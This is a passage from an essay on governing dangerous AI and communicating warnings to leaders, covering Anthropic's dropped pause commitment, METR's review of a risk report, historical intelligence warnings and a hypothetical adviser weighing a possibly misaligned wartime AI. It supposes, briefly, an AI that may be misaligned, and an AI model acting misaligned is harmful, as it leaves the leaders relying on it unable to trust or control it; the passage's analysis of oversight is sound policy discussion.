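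Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, but most had not. It also found that testing often could not establish whether a model had crossed a line.

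These reasons are serious, and none of them depends on underestimating the danger. Tan's race model, in which deploying first can make sense even when it is dangerous, leads to much the same conclusion. But the existence of rivals was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause does little good if the company can cancel it when pausing starts to hurt its business. A prime minister could give almost the same explanation for abandoning her own criteria in a war.

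Before the change, Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, defended revisable commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compares them to an early version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves, and argues that waiting for mature standards could take decades. This is a good reason to correct a criterion that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a weaker reason to relax one because a competitor is close behind, since the competitor's progress provides no new information about the model.

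The new policy did add regular public risk reports, which outsiders could criticise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. When two informed parties can read a criterion differently, a leader can choose the reading she prefers, so it helps to say in advance who will decide whether a model has met it.

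Anthropic paused training in August, six months after it dropped the promise, so a company can stop without a binding rule, at least briefly. For a government, the most useful rule may be one that makes exceptions visible. For example, a leader who wants to use an AI that has not passed its tests could be required to sign a waiver giving her reasons and send it to the legislature.

### Stating a warning so that a leader can use it

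A warning that reaches the leader intact still has to persuade her. Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto studied warnings of violent conflict in *Warning about War* (2020), including those before the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and the war in Georgia in 2008. They object to blaming failed warnings only on leaders who don't listen. They see a warning as an attempt to persuade, and think its success also depends on the political situation and the relationship between the warner and the recipient. An engineer who has never met the prime minister might therefore do well to take her finding to a general or scientist the prime minister already trusts.

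Vague wording lets people interpret a warning however they like. In 1951 American intelligence called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but found that a policymaker had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Ten years later the military chiefs told Kennedy that the Cuban landing had a "fair chance" of success. The general who had led their review later said they meant about 30%.

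In 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those who received them in words. This suggests that numbers don't encourage rash decisions, as some people worry they do by making a guess look like a measurement. Numbers did make people more overconfident when they had to produce the estimates themselves. The LeClerc and Joslyn experiment on icy roads also found that people decided better when they saw the probability.

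The warner should usually recommend an action too, since a leader who hears only about a danger may not see what she can do. But she may then reject the warning because she dislikes the action. In January 1994 General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant had described plans to kill Tutsi and that he intended to seize hidden weapons. UN officials feared another disaster like the one in Somalia three months earlier and told him not to. Also listing a smaller step, such as one more night of testing, makes it harder for the leader to dismiss the warning when she rejects the larger step.

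A technical adviser also can't know how the war is going, so the best recommendation may be conditional. On the earlier wartime assumptions, an adviser who puts the probability of misalignment at 3% could write, "Refuse, unless your generals put the chance of defeat without the AI above 40%." If she put it at 9.2%, she could just write "refuse", because even certain defeat would not justify accepting. The generals could then argue about the chance of defeat without having to deny that the AI may be misaligned.
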